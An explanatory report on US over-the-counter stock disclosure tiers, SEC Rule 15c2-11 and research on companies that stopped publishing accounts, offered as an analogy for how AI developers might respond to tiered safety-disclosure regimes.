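# Stock-market disclosure tiers as a model for AI safety disclosure

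## How US over-the-counter markets tie disclosure to trading

Over-the-counter (OTC) share trading takes place outside exchanges such as the New York Stock Exchange and Nasdaq, through broker-dealers, which are firms that buy and sell securities for customers and for themselves. OTC Markets Group is the main operator of this market in the United States, and its systems carry about 12,000 securities. In *250 years of market history just collided with a new SEC rule*, its chief executive, Cromwell Coulson (2026), put the value of trading in the first half of 2026 at $453 billion, nearly 95% of it in international companies that also trade on an exchange abroad. The American companies include community banks, mining ventures and young drug firms.

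OTC Markets Group sorts over-the-counter securities into tiers, largely by how much the company behind the shares (the *issuer*) publishes about itself. Issuers in the top tier must publish audited accounts, quarterly reports and prompt news, while those in the bottom tier don't have to publish anything. Issuers still have a reason to publish, because disclosure affects how their shares trade. This may matter outside finance, because outsiders also depend heavily on what AI companies choose to tell them.

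A *frontier model* is one of the most capable general AI models of its time. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), in force since 1 January 2026, defines it as a model trained with more than 10^26 computational operations. Developers of such models, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, run *safety evaluations*, which test whether a model can or would cause serious harm, such as by helping an amateur make a pathogen, or whether its safeguards hold. They report the results in a *system card*, a document released with the model that describes its tests, risks and safeguards. A developer's *safety framework* is its published policy for assessing and managing severe risks. *Internal deployment* means using a model inside the company without releasing it, so there is no launch for a system card to accompany.

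In both financial accounts and AI system cards, a company describes its own condition to outsiders who cannot easily check it, and the company will sometimes prefer to disclose nothing. It is unclear whether a system of tiers, with no compulsory disclosure in the lowest, would get AI developers to publish for the same reasons that it gets issuers to publish. Nobody seems to have published this exact comparison, so any parallel without a named source is an inference and should be treated with caution. The comparison could break down because someone who buys shares in a company that discloses nothing risks their own money and can insist on a lower price, whereas most of the people a dangerous model might harm have bought nothing from its developer.

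### The tiers from top to bottom

Companies whose shares trade on the OTC market report in different ways. Some file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets. A company generally has to register its shares with the SEC once it has more than $10 million in assets and either 2,000 shareholders of record or 500 who are not "accredited" investors, the SEC's category for people with enough money or expertise to look after themselves. *Publication or Submission of Quotations Without Specified Information* (2026), a rule change proposed by the SEC, lists these thresholds. Companies with a foreign listing may rely on what they publish for their home exchange. A company exempt from SEC registration can instead file its reports with OTC Markets Group under the firm's Alternative Reporting Standard.

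The table below lists a US company's duties in each tier. The duties for the top three tiers come from OTC Markets Group's *Market Comparison US Companies* (updated July 2026).

| Tier | What the company must publish | Audited accounts? | Who certifies and checks | Who may see quotes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OTCQX | Annual and quarterly or interim reports; material news | Yes | Auditor; management, once a year; OTC Markets Group, for completeness | Everyone |
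| OTCQB | The same | Yes | The same | Everyone |
| OTCID | The same | Not for companies exempt from SEC registration, unless another law requires it | Management, once a year; OTC Markets Group, for completeness | Everyone |
| Pink Limited | Nothing beyond the minimum that brokers need under SEC Rule 15c2-11 | No tier requirement | No certification; OTC Markets Group checks that the minimum is public | Everyone, beside a warning sign |
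| Expert Market | Nothing | No | Nobody | Broker-dealers, institutions and accredited investors |
| Grey market | Nothing | No | Nobody | Nobody, since there are no quotes |

OTCQX, the top tier, is for established companies, which must meet size and governance standards as well as publish information. A very small company therefore cannot qualify through disclosure alone. A US company needs a market value of at least $25 million to join and $10 million to stay, a share price of at least $0.25 on entry, two independent directors, an audit committee with an independent majority and an annual shareholder meeting. OTC Markets Group excludes penny stocks (roughly, low-priced shares of companies with little revenue or few assets) and bankrupt companies. It charges $6,000 to apply and $26,880 a year.

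OTCQB, the "venture" tier, drops most of the size tests but keeps the publishing duties. OTC Markets Group's *OTCQB Rules* (2026) run to 17 pages and show how much detail such duties need to be enforceable. A US company's auditor must be registered with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of public companies. The auditor's opinion may not be adverse, disclaimed or qualified, so a company fails the test if its auditor declines to vouch for its accounts, even if it has published them. Interim accounts need not be audited. The company must promptly release any news that might reasonably be expected to move its share price, and must act to dispel unfounded rumours that move it. Management confirms the company's public profile every six months. A company that will miss a reporting deadline has one business day after the due date to publish a notice, which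 gives it five more days for a quarterly report and 15 for an annual one. The annual fee is $16,500.

OTCID, the "basic" tier, is the lowest tier in which a company itself has obligations to OTC Markets Group. It has no minimum share price, market value or number of shares in public hands, and costs $8,040 a year. Sources differ on whether it requires audits. Robinson Cole's *Simplified Roadmap for OTC Markets Quotation*, a law firm's guide from March 2026, lists audited annual accounts among the requirements. OTC Markets Group's own table from July waives them for companies exempt from SEC registration, and Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *OTC Markets Listing Requirements 2026*, a securities lawyer's guide from August, includes the same exemption. The table is the more reliable source because OTC Markets Group operates the market. Under its rules, a small company that is exempt from SEC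 registration can qualify for OTCID with accounts that no outside accountant has examined.

Under the Alternative Reporting Standard, management's signature takes the place of an auditor's. The chief executive and chief financial officer sign a statement that each annual report is accurate, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Annual and Quarterly Reporting Under the OTC Markets Alternative Reporting Standard*. A separate yearly certification covers which reporting rules apply to the company and whether it understands them. OTC Markets Group's analysts look for gaps, errors and inconsistencies and ask the company to correct them. The firm wrote in *An Investor’s Guide* (2021) that it does no "merit reviews", so a complete and accurate report on a failing business passes.

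Pink Limited lets broker-dealers publicly quote a company's shares with little or no involvement from the company, as long as the minimum information under Rule 15c2-11 is public. The company certifies nothing, and its filings may be late. OTC Markets Group's *Pink Limited Market* describes the yellow yield sign on these shares as a warning and adds that brokers may impose their own restrictions. Broker-dealers and banks can also arrange US trading in a foreign company's shares without asking the company, which may report fully to its home exchange while having no dealings with OTC Markets Group. A low tier shows that an issuer has not engaged with this particular market, so it is weaker evidence of secrecy than it may appear.

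The Expert Market is for shares that lack even the minimum disclosure, along with some that carry other restrictions. For shares that fail the information rule, brokers may show only *unsolicited* quotes, which represent a customer's own order, and only broker-dealers, institutions and accredited investors receive them. OTC Markets Group's *The Expert Market* (2023) notes that trading itself is mostly unrestricted. FINRA, the self-regulatory body for US brokers, still publishes the price of most completed trades, so an ordinary investor can see what a share last sold for but not what anyone would pay now.

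The grey market has no quotes, so a broker with a seller has to find a buyer by other means. OTC Markets Group (2021) presented the Expert Market as an improvement, since unsolicited orders at least give professionals some idea of the price. Brokers may leave a share in the grey market because the company publishes nothing, because no investor is interested in it, or because of a regulatory problem.

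Whatever a security's tier, OTC Markets Group marks it "Caveat Emptor" (buyer beware), with a skull and crossbones, when it sees a public-interest concern about the security, the company or its management. To lose the mark, a company generally has to publish current information and qualify for Pink Limited, and OTC Markets Group has to decide that the concern has passed, which typically takes at least 30 days.

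OTC Markets Group's *Third Quarter 2025 Highlights* (2025) lists 553 companies on OTCQX, 1,097 on OTCQB and 1,077 on OTCID at the end of September 2025. In total, 2,727 companies had continuing duties to the operator, in a market of about 12,000 securities. The comparison is rough because one company can have several securities, but most over-the-counter securities evidently trade without the issuer having agreed to any such duties. The firm counted 3,336 securities on the Expert Market in September 2023, of which 2,495 were domestic. Many of those belonged to defunct companies or to companies that had *gone dark*, meaning they had ended public reporting while outsiders still held their shares.

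### Rule 15c2-11, step by step

Labels alone would only mildly embarrass a company that discloses nothing. Rule 15c2-11 has more serious consequences. The SEC adopted it in 1971 to stop frauds that used shell companies with few assets and rarely traded shares. A published price could make a shell company look like a going concern, and brokers were publishing prices for companies they knew nothing about. The rule applies when a broker-dealer wants to publish a quote for a share outside an exchange.

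1. The broker-dealer collects a specified set of documents about the issuer. For a company that files with the SEC these are its prospectus or its periodic reports. For a company with no such duty there is a "catch-all" list of business and financial information. The broker-dealer also has to look at certain supplementary material, such as any recent SEC order suspending trading in the issuer's securities.
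2. It reviews the documents, and must have a reasonable basis for believing that they are accurate and come from a reliable source. Since the 2020 amendments the documents must generally also be current and open to the public.
3. It files a Form 211 with FINRA, and may begin to quote once FINRA clears the form. A quotation system such as OTC Markets Group's can do the review instead and announce the result, and broker-dealers may then rely on that.
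4. Other broker-dealers can now quote the same share without repeating the review. The SEC calls this the *piggyback* exception. It lasts only while quotes keep appearing, with no gap of more than four business days in a row, and while the issuer's information stays recent enough.
5. If OTC Markets Group or FINRA announces that the information has lapsed, broker-dealers have up to 15 calendar days before the public quotes must stop.

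The rule also exempts exchange-listed shares and heavily traded shares of companies with large assets, where the SEC sees less risk of manipulation. The Expert Market depends on the exception for unsolicited customer orders. The SEC's *Publication or Submission of Quotations Without Specified Information* (2020), which adopted the current version of the rule, narrowed that exception so that brokers cannot use it for orders from company insiders or affiliates unless the company's information is current and public. In the Expert Market, brokers therefore have to confirm to OTC Markets Group that the customer behind each such quote is neither an insider nor an affiliate. Insiders and affiliates, who have the most say over whether a company publishes, are thus among those who lose most directly when it does not.

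All five steps bind broker-dealers or quotation systems, not the issuer, so a company below the SEC's registration thresholds can decline to publish accounts without violating Rule 15c2-11. OTC Markets Group has been a little inconsistent about how free that choice is. On its website, it tells companies exempt from registration that the antifraud rules generally oblige them to make information public anyway. In its investor's guide, it says that companies unwilling to meet its reporting standard "always have the option" of registering with the SEC or having their shares quoted on the Expert Market. The safest reading is that such a company can lawfully stay silent, but neither it nor its insiders can trade on information the public doesn't have.

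An SEC-registered company, by contrast, has its own duty to report. In 2023, 689 of the domestic securities on the Expert Market belonged to registrants that were behind on their reports, in violation of that duty.

For everyone else, the sanction is the loss of the *public quote*, a price at which a broker-dealer publicly offers to buy or sell. A market maker is a broker-dealer that stands ready to trade a share on its own account, usually buying at a slightly lower price than it sells at, and the difference is the spread. No market maker posts public quotes on the Expert Market. OTC Markets Group warns that spreads there are significantly wider, volatility is higher, and *liquidity* (how easily a share can be traded without moving its price or paying a wide spread) is lower. Shareholders keep their shares and can still sell them, but to fewer buyers and usually on worse terms.

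A *gate*, as used here, is a rule or intermediary that denies something valuable to anyone who does not disclose. Rule 15c2-11 is a gate that works through brokers, which the SEC already supervised. The SEC did not have to inspect thousands of tiny issuers, many of them outside its reporting rules, because nearly all of them needed a broker.

### How the tiers took shape

The link between disclosure and trading developed piecemeal. OTC Markets Group's predecessor, the National Quotation Bureau, began in 1911 and for decades sent brokers a list of prices each morning, printed on pink paper. These "Pink Sheets", which Coulson compares to a phone book, came with little standardised information about the companies listed.

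The first attempt to make publication a condition of being quoted came in 1999. The National Association of Securities Dealers, FINRA's forerunner, ran an electronic rival to the Pink Sheets called the OTC Bulletin Board, and its new eligibility rule removed companies that did not file current reports with the SEC or with a banking or insurance regulator. A company that refused lost its place on the Bulletin Board, but its brokers could carry on quoting it in the Pink Sheets. (What companies did when they faced that choice, and again in 2021, is the subject of the next section.)

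In 2007 the Pink Sheets company introduced the Caveat Emptor label and tiers based on the information companies provided, with a "No Information" category at the bottom. These measures only warned investors. Brokers could keep publicly quoting a company in the bottom category because the old piggyback exception let them copy one another's quotes for years after the original review. The SEC found brokers quoting shares of companies that had ceased operations or no longer existed.

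Even so, when the SEC tightened the rule in 2020, it found public information for 6,886 of the 9,895 companies with quoted OTC securities, or about 70%. Many of those companies had a legal duty to file with the SEC or a foreign regulator, so not all of them were disclosing voluntarily. But the figure does suggest that a tier with no requirements does not necessarily empty the tiers above it. The SEC was concerned about the other 30%, and about the ordinary investors who own most OTC shares and have little to check a promoter's claims against when a company publishes nothing.

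From September 2021, the 2020 amendments barred brokers from using the piggyback exception to maintain a market in a company without current public information, according to an SEC notice to the industry. OTC Markets Group closed its "No Information" category, and 2,247 of the category's securities had moved to the Expert Market by mid-October, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group.

In July 2025 OTC Markets Group replaced Pink Current, the tier for companies that kept their information up to date, with OTCID, which also required a management certification and a verified profile. OTC Markets Group (2025) reported that 1,237 securities had qualified by the launch. The firm moved the rest down to Pink Limited or the Expert Market. These presumably included some whose issuers had published the same accounts as before but had not signed the new forms.

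Changes in 2026 have mostly made the upper tiers harder to enter. In April, OTC Markets Group raised the market value required to enter OTCQX from $10 million to $25 million, and the minimum share price required to enter OTCQB from one cent to five. In May, the SEC proposed a reform of public offerings that, by Coulson's account, would give roughly 81% of public companies quicker ways to sell new shares, which would make registering more attractive. An SEC proposal from March would limit Rule 15c2-11 to equity securities, which would exempt bonds but change nothing for shares. Hamilton & Associates Law Group still described that proposal as pending in August.

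In the March document, the SEC asks whether it should revive a 2020 idea for an exemption that would let brokers quote grey-market shares to professional investors. With this exemption, companies would probably lose less by withholding information, since it would restore some of the quoting that the 2020 amendments ended. Four and a half years after those amendments took hold, the SEC is still asking the public how often companies outside its reporting system choose to withhold their information, and how this affects liquidity and shareholders.

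### A company that stops publishing

A hypothetical maker of irrigation pumps has a few hundred shareholders and is small enough to be exempt from SEC registration. Its shares trade on OTCQB, and it reports under the Alternative Reporting Standard. Business is slow, and the directors decide that the company can do without the audit.

Without audited accounts, the company no longer qualifies for OTCQB. OTC Markets Group notifies it and allows some time to fix the problem, but the company applies for OTCID instead. Its annual fee falls from $16,500 to $8,040, and it saves the auditor's fee. So far the company has lost the OTCQB label and some credibility, but investors still get quarterly figures and a management signature, and anyone can still see the quotes.

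The following year it stops reporting. Its accounts for the quarter ending 30 June are due 45 days later, on 14 August. It could file a notice of late filing and gain five days, to 19 August, but it does not intend to publish by then either. A company that fails to meet the requirements is automatically removed from OTCID, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *A Beginner’s Guide to Listing on the OTCID Basic Market*, though OTC Markets Group says it gives companies time to fix the problem first. The shares drop to Pink Limited. A yield sign appears next to the price and some brokers become wary, but market makers can keep quoting the shares because the company's last published accounts are still recent enough for Rule 15c2-11.

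Eventually they are not. OTC Markets Group announces that the information is no longer current, the 15-day grace period runs out, and the shares move to the Expert Market. The market makers' prices disappear. Suppose that the day before, they were bidding 40 cents and offering at 42. The only orders left might be one customer's bid at 25 cents and another's offer at 55. A shareholder who needs to sell 10,000 shares that week gets $2,500 where $4,000 was available before, although nothing about the pumps has changed. (The prices are made up, but a wider spread is what OTC Markets Group tells investors to expect.)

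Buyers are also harder to find because many brokers restrict trading more than the rule requires. When the 2021 changes took effect, Interactive Brokers, a large online broker, told its clients that they could close positions in "unsolicited quotes only" shares but not open them. The founder, who owns a third of the company and would like to retire, is worse off than the outside shareholders, because no broker may display an insider's order while the company isn't disclosing information. If customers also stop placing orders, the shares move to the grey market.

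If the directors then change their minds and publish everything, quotes do not resume automatically. A broker-dealer has to be willing to quote the shares, review the company's documents and get FINRA to clear a new Form 211, much as if the shares had never traded.

The company never broke Rule 15c2-11, and the tier it ended up in had no requirements for it to meet. Before September 2021, it could have disclosed just as little and kept its public quotes.

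## What happened to companies when silence cost them a public quote

Lawmakers and regulators have made it harder for over-the-counter (OTC) companies to withhold information on three occasions. In 1964 Congress required the larger ones to register with the SEC and publish accounts. In 1999 the Bulletin Board began to remove companies that did not file with a regulator, and in 2021 the amended Rule 15c2-11 took public quotes away from companies without current information. Economists have studied each of these changes, and another study compares thousands of companies across the OTC venues and tiers in the 2000s.

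The studies found fairly similar outcomes, but the causes are less clear because companies partly chose their own tier and, in 2021, any company that published its accounts also kept its quote.

### How many companies began to publish

In *When Disclosure Pays*, Bartlett and Honigsberg (2025) examined the 2021 change using a sample of over 3,000 OTC securities that lacked current disclosure when the SEC announced the final rule in September 2020. They found that the companies behind roughly 800 of them began to disclose before the deadline of 28 September 2021. The rest, nearly three-quarters of the sample, lost their public quotes.

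These companies were the holdouts. They had been free to publish for years and had declined. The 800 that came forward would have raised the share of quoted companies with public information from about 70% to something like 78%. (This is rough, since the SEC counted companies and Bartlett and Honigsberg counted securities.)

Some of the companies that did not publish were defunct and had nobody to draw up their accounts. The headline figures do not separate them from working companies whose directors chose not to publish, so three-quarters probably overstates how often a working company will give up its public quote to avoid publishing.

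Far fewer companies held out after 1964. The amendments of that year required OTC companies with at least $1 million in assets and 750 shareholders (later 500) to register with the SEC, publish audited accounts, send shareholders detailed information before votes, and report insiders' holdings and trades. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2005) reconstructs the price history of 1,196 OTC companies from old issues of *Barron's*, a financial newspaper. When the law took effect, 215 of the companies still in the sample had none of these duties before and were apparently large enough to be covered. By the end of 1967, 158 of them had filed and 30 had moved to an exchange. The other 27 (13%) had done neither, though some of them had been bought by companies that did not file either.

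The result of the 1999 rule was closer to that of 2021, even though companies that left the Bulletin Board could still be quoted on the Pink Sheets. Bushee and Leuz (2005), in *Economic Consequences of SEC Disclosure Regulation*, found that the cost of compliance forced smaller companies off the board. Greenstone and colleagues, summarising that study, described the number that left as "a large fraction".

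Others complied at the last moment. The Los Angeles Times' *NASD to Begin Delisting Certain Bulletin Board Stocks* described a backlog of late filings at the SEC from companies hoping to get back on the board. Jack Norberg, who ran a brokerage specialising in thinly traded shares, told the newspaper that the rule would not remove frauds, because fraudulent companies would do whatever it took to keep their listings. Some companies evidently kept filing late. In November 2005 regulators tightened the rule to exclude any company that missed its deadline three times in two years, even if it filed within the grace period each time (SEC, 2006).

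So many more companies complied in the 1960s for two obvious reasons. A company that stayed silent after 1964 was breaking federal law, whereas in 1999 and 2021 many silent companies only lost their public quote. The companies were also much bigger. Greenstone and colleagues put the median market value of the companies most affected in 1964 at $57 million in 2005 dollars, and the average at about $280 million. The companies in Bushee and Leuz's study averaged about $9 million. Size matters because an audit takes a much larger share of a small company's income than of a large one's. Since both the law and the size of the companies differed, we can't tell from these three episodes how much each contributed.

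### What companies lost by staying silent

Before the 2021 deadline, the securities that later lost their public quotes averaged nearly six market makers, and about 90% had two-sided quotes, meaning displayed prices for both buying and selling. Afterwards they averaged fewer than three, and under 15% had two-sided quotes. The cost of buying a share and selling it again rose sharply.

Much of this drop follows from the rule, since a two-sided quote on the Expert Market requires one customer who wants to buy and another who wants to sell at the same time. The fall from 90% to 15% is good evidence that the sanction was severe, but we can infer little from it about whether investors punish silence, because the same companies were just as silent when 90% of them had two-sided quotes.

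According to Greenstone and colleagues, Bushee and Leuz associated leaving the Bulletin Board under the 1999 rule with a fall of 6% to 25% in a company's market value. Companies in decline were presumably more likely to leave, so part of this loss might have happened anyway.

Brüggemann, Kaul and colleagues (2017) made a much broader comparison in *The Twilight Zone*, following 10,294 US companies that traded over the counter at some point between 2001 and 2010 and recording each company's venue month by month. Most were tiny, with a median market value of $16 million. They measured liquidity by the fraction of the company's stock that changed hands and the proportion of days on which the share price didn't change, since a price that stays the same on most days usually means hardly anyone is trading the share. They counted a loss of roughly 61% or more over three months as a crash, and combined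 this with a measure of how lopsided the share's daily returns were.

The table shows their unadjusted averages. The exchange row covers only companies that moved between an exchange and the OTC market, so its averages are not typical of exchange-listed companies.

| Venue, 2001–2010 | Trading days with no price change | Three-month periods with a crash |
|---|---|---|
| Grey market | 93% | 25% |
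| Pink Sheets | 80% | 13% |
| Bulletin Board | 58% | 8% |
| Nasdaq's small-company market | 26% | 2% |
| Traditional exchanges | 14% | 3% |

The order of the OTC venues, which matches how strict their disclosure rules were, stayed the same when Brüggemann and colleagues adjusted for company size, share price and volatility. It also held with *firm fixed effects*, a method that compares each company with itself at different times, which removes permanent differences between companies. They also looked at 2,573 moves down from the Bulletin Board and 821 moves up to it. Liquidity changed abruptly around the month of the move, in the expected direction, with little sign of a trend in the six months before.

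The Pink Sheets tiers introduced in 2007 showed a similar gradient. Liquidity was highest for companies labelled "Current Information" and fell progressively through "Limited Information", "No Information", the grey market and shares marked Caveat Emptor. Crash risk fell steadily as the information improved. Liquidity was more than half a standard deviation higher in the Current Information tier than in the grey market, a large difference for a comparison that already accounts for size and volatility.

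Shares in companies that published no disclosures were harder to trade than shares in companies that did, even before the non-publishers lost their public quotes. This penalty evidently didn't persuade most of them to publish, since over 3,000 securities still lacked current disclosure 13 years after the labels appeared.

### Information or the quote?

Companies that began to disclose in 2021 gained market makers, and their spreads narrowed immediately after the first disclosure. Their share prices also jumped, though Bartlett and Honigsberg have described the size of the jump in two ways.

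In the abstract of their April 2025 paper, Bartlett and Honigsberg report an average gain of 19.5% over three days, after subtracting the market's movement, for newly compliant companies that revealed a larger loss than in their previous disclosure. In a summary for a Harvard Law School forum that September, they give the same 19.5% for companies in general when they first signalled compliance, along with 27.0% over six days. They add that companies with no revenue or widening losses also gained. The two averages could coincide, but it seems more likely that one description is imprecise. The abstract is more specific, so it is safer to treat 19.5% as the figure for companies with larger losses. The more interesting finding, that shares rose even when the news was bad, appears in both accounts.

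Bartlett and Honigsberg conclude that the market rewarded companies for committing to the new regime, whatever their accounts contained. But a company that published its accounts in 2021 also signalled to investors that its shares would keep their public quote, which was valuable in itself.

A rough calculation suggests that keeping the quote could account for the whole price rise when a silent company showed that it would comply, even if investors learned nothing from its accounts. Suppose investors thought a silent company had a 75% chance of losing its quote, about the proportion that did, and that the loss would cut the value of its shares by 22%. The shares would then trade about 16.5% below their value with a secure quote (0.75 × 22%). When the company showed that it would comply, the discount would disappear and the price would rise by almost 20%. The 22% is chosen to fit, but it lies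 within the range of 6% to 25% for companies that left the Bulletin Board in 1999, and those companies could still be quoted elsewhere.

The 1964 amendments are a better test of whether disclosure has value of its own, because they required it by law and did not make brokers' quotes depend on filing. Greenstone and colleagues studied share prices in the ten weeks around the SEC's announcement that a company had first complied. Companies that were new to all the requirements gained about 3.5% more than similar companies on the New York and American stock exchanges, which had been under the same rules since 1934. OTC companies that already published accounts, and only had to add information about votes and insiders, gained about the same. Prices were flat relative to the comparison group in the weeks before and after this period.

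Greenstone and colleagues also estimated the total effect from January 1963, before Congress took up the bill, to November 1965, when most companies had complied. For companies new to all the requirements, it was between 11.5% and 22.1%. This estimate is less well supported than the one for the ten weeks. The unadjusted gap between these companies and their exchange-listed counterparts was 7.8 percentage points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The larger numbers depend on a standard model that adjusts for the market's movement and for companies' size, valuation and recent performance. The model gets some support from the 58 weeks after November 1965, when there was little news about the law and it showed no unusual returns. A 2004 study by Ferrell found little difference between OTC and listed companies over a similar period, but Greenstone and colleagues point out that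 it did not separate companies that were new to disclosure from those that had already registered.

Even here, investors may have been paying for tighter limits on managers rather than for information. Between 1962 and 1966, profits at the newly covered companies grew faster than at listed companies, by 35% to 44% on the measure Greenstone and colleagues used. They suggest that managers who had to report their pay and dealings were less free to run the company for their own benefit. Some of the shareholders' gain may therefore have been money that insiders would otherwise have taken, though how much cannot be determined from the study.

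When a company fell behind on its SEC reports, the Bulletin Board added an "E" to its ticker while the shares continued to trade there. Brüggemann and colleagues found that liquidity dropped and crash risk rose as soon as the letter appeared. The effect was smaller for companies that later caught up than for those that were eventually removed. Investors were probably reacting both to the missing report and to the risk that the company would lose its place on the board.

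On balance, disclosure seems to improve trading whether or not a public quote depends on it. But the very large price gains of 2021 could have come mostly from the quote rather than the disclosure.

### How much is self-selection?

Companies decide whether to publish partly based on how they are doing, so the effect of publishing is hard to isolate. The 800 or so companies that chose to disclose in 2021 were presumably those with the most to gain or the least to hide, such as a company that planned to sell new shares and already had usable accounts. Such a company's gain is weak evidence of what would have happened to the shares of a silent company had it published. Bartlett and Honigsberg take the benefits that the silent companies passed up as a sign of how costly disclosure must have looked to them.

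Greenstone and colleagues reduced the problem by sorting companies by their size and reporting duties before the 1964 law, regardless of what each company later chose to do. But the companies new to disclosure were not typical either. Most had passed up public share offerings, or the easier trading of an exchange, and so avoided the disclosure rules that came with them. The study therefore measures the effect of disclosure on companies that had been avoiding it. The effect on an average company could be smaller if the avoiders were those whose insiders were taking the most from shareholders, or larger if the companies with the most to gain from disclosure had already volunteered.

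In the OTC venues of the 2000s, companies often did not choose their own position, because market makers decided where to quote a share, OTC Markets Group assigned the labels, and the duty to file with the SEC depended on size and the number of shareholders. Selection could still bias comparisons between companies. A company that is running out of money may stop paying its accountant, and so stop reporting, just as investors lose interest in its shares. Comparing the company with its own past doesn't remove this bias, because its finances have changed too.

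Brüggemann and colleagues give two good reasons to doubt that failing businesses explain the gradient between the tiers. First, the gradient appeared only among non-financial companies. Banks and insurers file reports with their own regulators, so investors who read them may know a lot about a bank even if its Pink Sheets tier is low. If failing businesses explained the gradient, it should have appeared among financial companies too. Second, the Pink Sheets tightened its rules for everyone four times, which no single company could have chosen. After these changes, liquidity rose and crash risk fell compared with the Bulletin Board, and by 2010 the two markets had roughly converged.

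The research still describes its results as associations, and that caution seems right. Self-selection could explain a good part of the price changes in 1999 and 2021. It explains the differences in liquidity less convincingly, because they appear in several comparisons where companies had little say.

### Gains for companies that already reported

Bushee and Leuz's most surprising finding is that companies already filing with the SEC saw their share prices rise and their liquidity improve permanently after the 1999 rule. The rule gave these companies no new duties, and they published nothing extra because of it.

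Bushee and Leuz interpret this as a spillover, a benefit to one company from the disclosure of others. It could arise because investors use one mining company's accounts to judge another's, or because they trust a market more once the companies that publish nothing have left it. Investors may also move their money from the companies that left to those that stayed, in which case part of the reporting companies' gain would come at the expense of those that left.

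Spillovers are one of the main arguments for compulsory disclosure, because a company that weighs only its own costs and benefits will publish too little if some of the benefit goes to others. But there is little evidence for them. The 1999 result comes from one study of very small companies. Christian Leuz later reviewed the field with Peter Wysocki in *The Economics of Disclosure and Financial Reporting Regulation* (2015), and they concluded that studies showing a causal effect of disclosure rules are relatively rare, and that there is even less evidence on market-wide effects.

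### Why so many stayed where they were

If disclosure raises the value of a company's shares, it is odd that so many companies avoid it. At the start of 1963, just over half of the OTC companies whose market value Greenstone and colleagues could determine were worth more than the smallest quarter of companies on the New York and American exchanges. Many probably could have listed there but chose not to. The researchers estimate that the 1964 law gave shareholders of the newly covered companies in their sample a gain of between $3.2 billion and $6.2 billion, in 2005 dollars, which they had not managed to get for themselves.

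Greenstone and colleagues offer several explanations. Insiders may have owned more than half the shares, so nobody could outvote them. They would also have wanted compensation for anything they personally lost through disclosure. And a shareholder who campaigned for disclosure would have borne the full cost of the campaign but shared the gains with everyone else. Bartlett and Honigsberg raise a similar concern about the Expert Market, where insiders decide whether a company publishes and outside shareholders bear the consequences. A founder who doesn't intend to sell and doesn't want to disclose the company's payments to relatives may be content to leave the company on the Expert Market.

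Few companies moved up, either. More than 3,000 new companies appeared in the OTC market between 2001 and 2010, and less than 7% reached an exchange in that period. Of 3,697 companies in the Pink Sheets and grey market in June 2003, 77% were still there five years later, 8% had moved up to the Bulletin Board, 1% had reached an exchange, and the rest had left the market. Of 2,638 companies on the Bulletin Board in June 2005, 37% had dropped to a lower venue by June 2010, and only 6% had reached an exchange. Most companies that did reach an exchange had been filing with the SEC well before they moved, so disclosure may be necessary for promotion, though few companies that disclose are promoted.

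These figures cover moves between venues, and a company needs more than good disclosure to join an exchange. They don't cover moves between Pink Sheets information tiers, which may have been more common.

### Who used the labels

The Pink Sheets labels of 2007 were only warnings, but over the next three months liquidity improved for companies labelled "Current Information" and worsened for those labelled "No Information", according to Brüggemann and colleagues' account of a study by Jiang, Petroni and Wang. *Private Intermediary Innovation and Market Liquidity* (Jiang, Petroni and Wang, 2015) also found that share prices moved in line with these changes around a key date before the labels came out, apparently because some investors had worked out which companies would benefit.

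Better disclosure made shares easier to sell and less likely to crash, but the labels and reporting rules did much less for people who bought the shares anyway. Brüggemann and colleagues calculated risk-adjusted returns for companies under different reporting regimes and found very poor returns under nearly all of them. Among Pink Sheets and grey-market companies not listed in the commercial reference manuals for investors, shares of those that filed with the SEC lost an average of 5.3% a month, and shares of those that did not file lost 4.9%.

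Their explanation is that more experienced investors stay away when information is poor. Those who remain include many small investors who hope for a very large payoff and push prices too high. Short selling, a way to profit from a falling price, is very difficult in this market, so little brings prices back down. If this is right, information helps investors who look at it and are willing to walk away, but does little to protect those who buy regardless. The studies did not look at people who neither trade nor own the shares.

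### Predictions for AI developers

If the tiers are a good model for AI safety disclosure, we would expect developers to behave roughly as follows. Applying evidence from small companies' accounts to AI safety is an inference, and some of these predictions have better support than others.

1. **Most developers that publish little will continue to do so, even when it becomes costly.** This is what happened in 2021, though the silent companies then included defunct ones. The largest AI developers can easily afford to publish, which makes them more like the companies of 1964, most of which complied. But those companies had a legal duty, so the prediction applies best where disclosure is a condition of some benefit and the developer can do without it.
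2. **Labels without a gate will leave many developers silent.** Thirteen years of Pink Sheets labels made trading harder for uninformative companies without persuading thousands of them to publish. Safety rankings should have a similarly limited effect if nothing else depends on them.
3. **Few developers will climb.** Those that publish detailed safety evaluations will mostly be those that did so from the start, and more developers will slip to a lower standard than rise to a higher one. The evidence for this comes from moves between trading venues, which depend on size and success as well as disclosure, so it is only suggestive.
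4. **Developers that already publish will gain when others have to.** They should therefore be more willing than others to support compulsory disclosure. This rests mainly on the 1999 study.
5. **Tier labels will inform only the people who trade on them.** An investor or customer who reads a system card can decide not to buy. Someone who has no dealings with the developer has no such decision to make, and a low label gives them no way to make the developer pay for its silence.

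## Why silence is costly when buyers bear the risk, and cheap when they do not

Thousands of over-the-counter companies published nothing for years, and most stayed silent even when that meant losing their public quotes. According to a well-known result in economics, set out in two 1981 papers, this should hardly ever happen. If buyers think carefully and disclosure is free, every seller with anything better than the worst possible news will reveal it without a regulator requiring it. One of several conditions for this result is that the buyer bears the harm from a bad product, which is roughly true of shares but may be far from true of AI models.

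### The unraveling argument

Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, imagines a monopolist selling boxes of apples. Buyers know that each box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague but can't lie. If the seller promises "at least six" apples, buyers should conclude that the box holds exactly six, because a seller with seven would have promised seven and charged more. If the seller promises nothing, buyers should conclude that the box is empty. The seller can work this out too, so the seller states the true number.

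When there are many sellers, disclosure spreads from the best to the worst, which economists call *unraveling*. Smith's Stanford lecture notes, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, give the example of students whose grade averages are spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students above 3.8 reveal their grades, the silent ones average 2.9, so everyone between 2.9 and 3.8 would look better by revealing theirs. Once they do, the average of those still silent falls to 2.45, and more students have a reason to reveal. This continues until only the worst student has nothing to gain from revealing.

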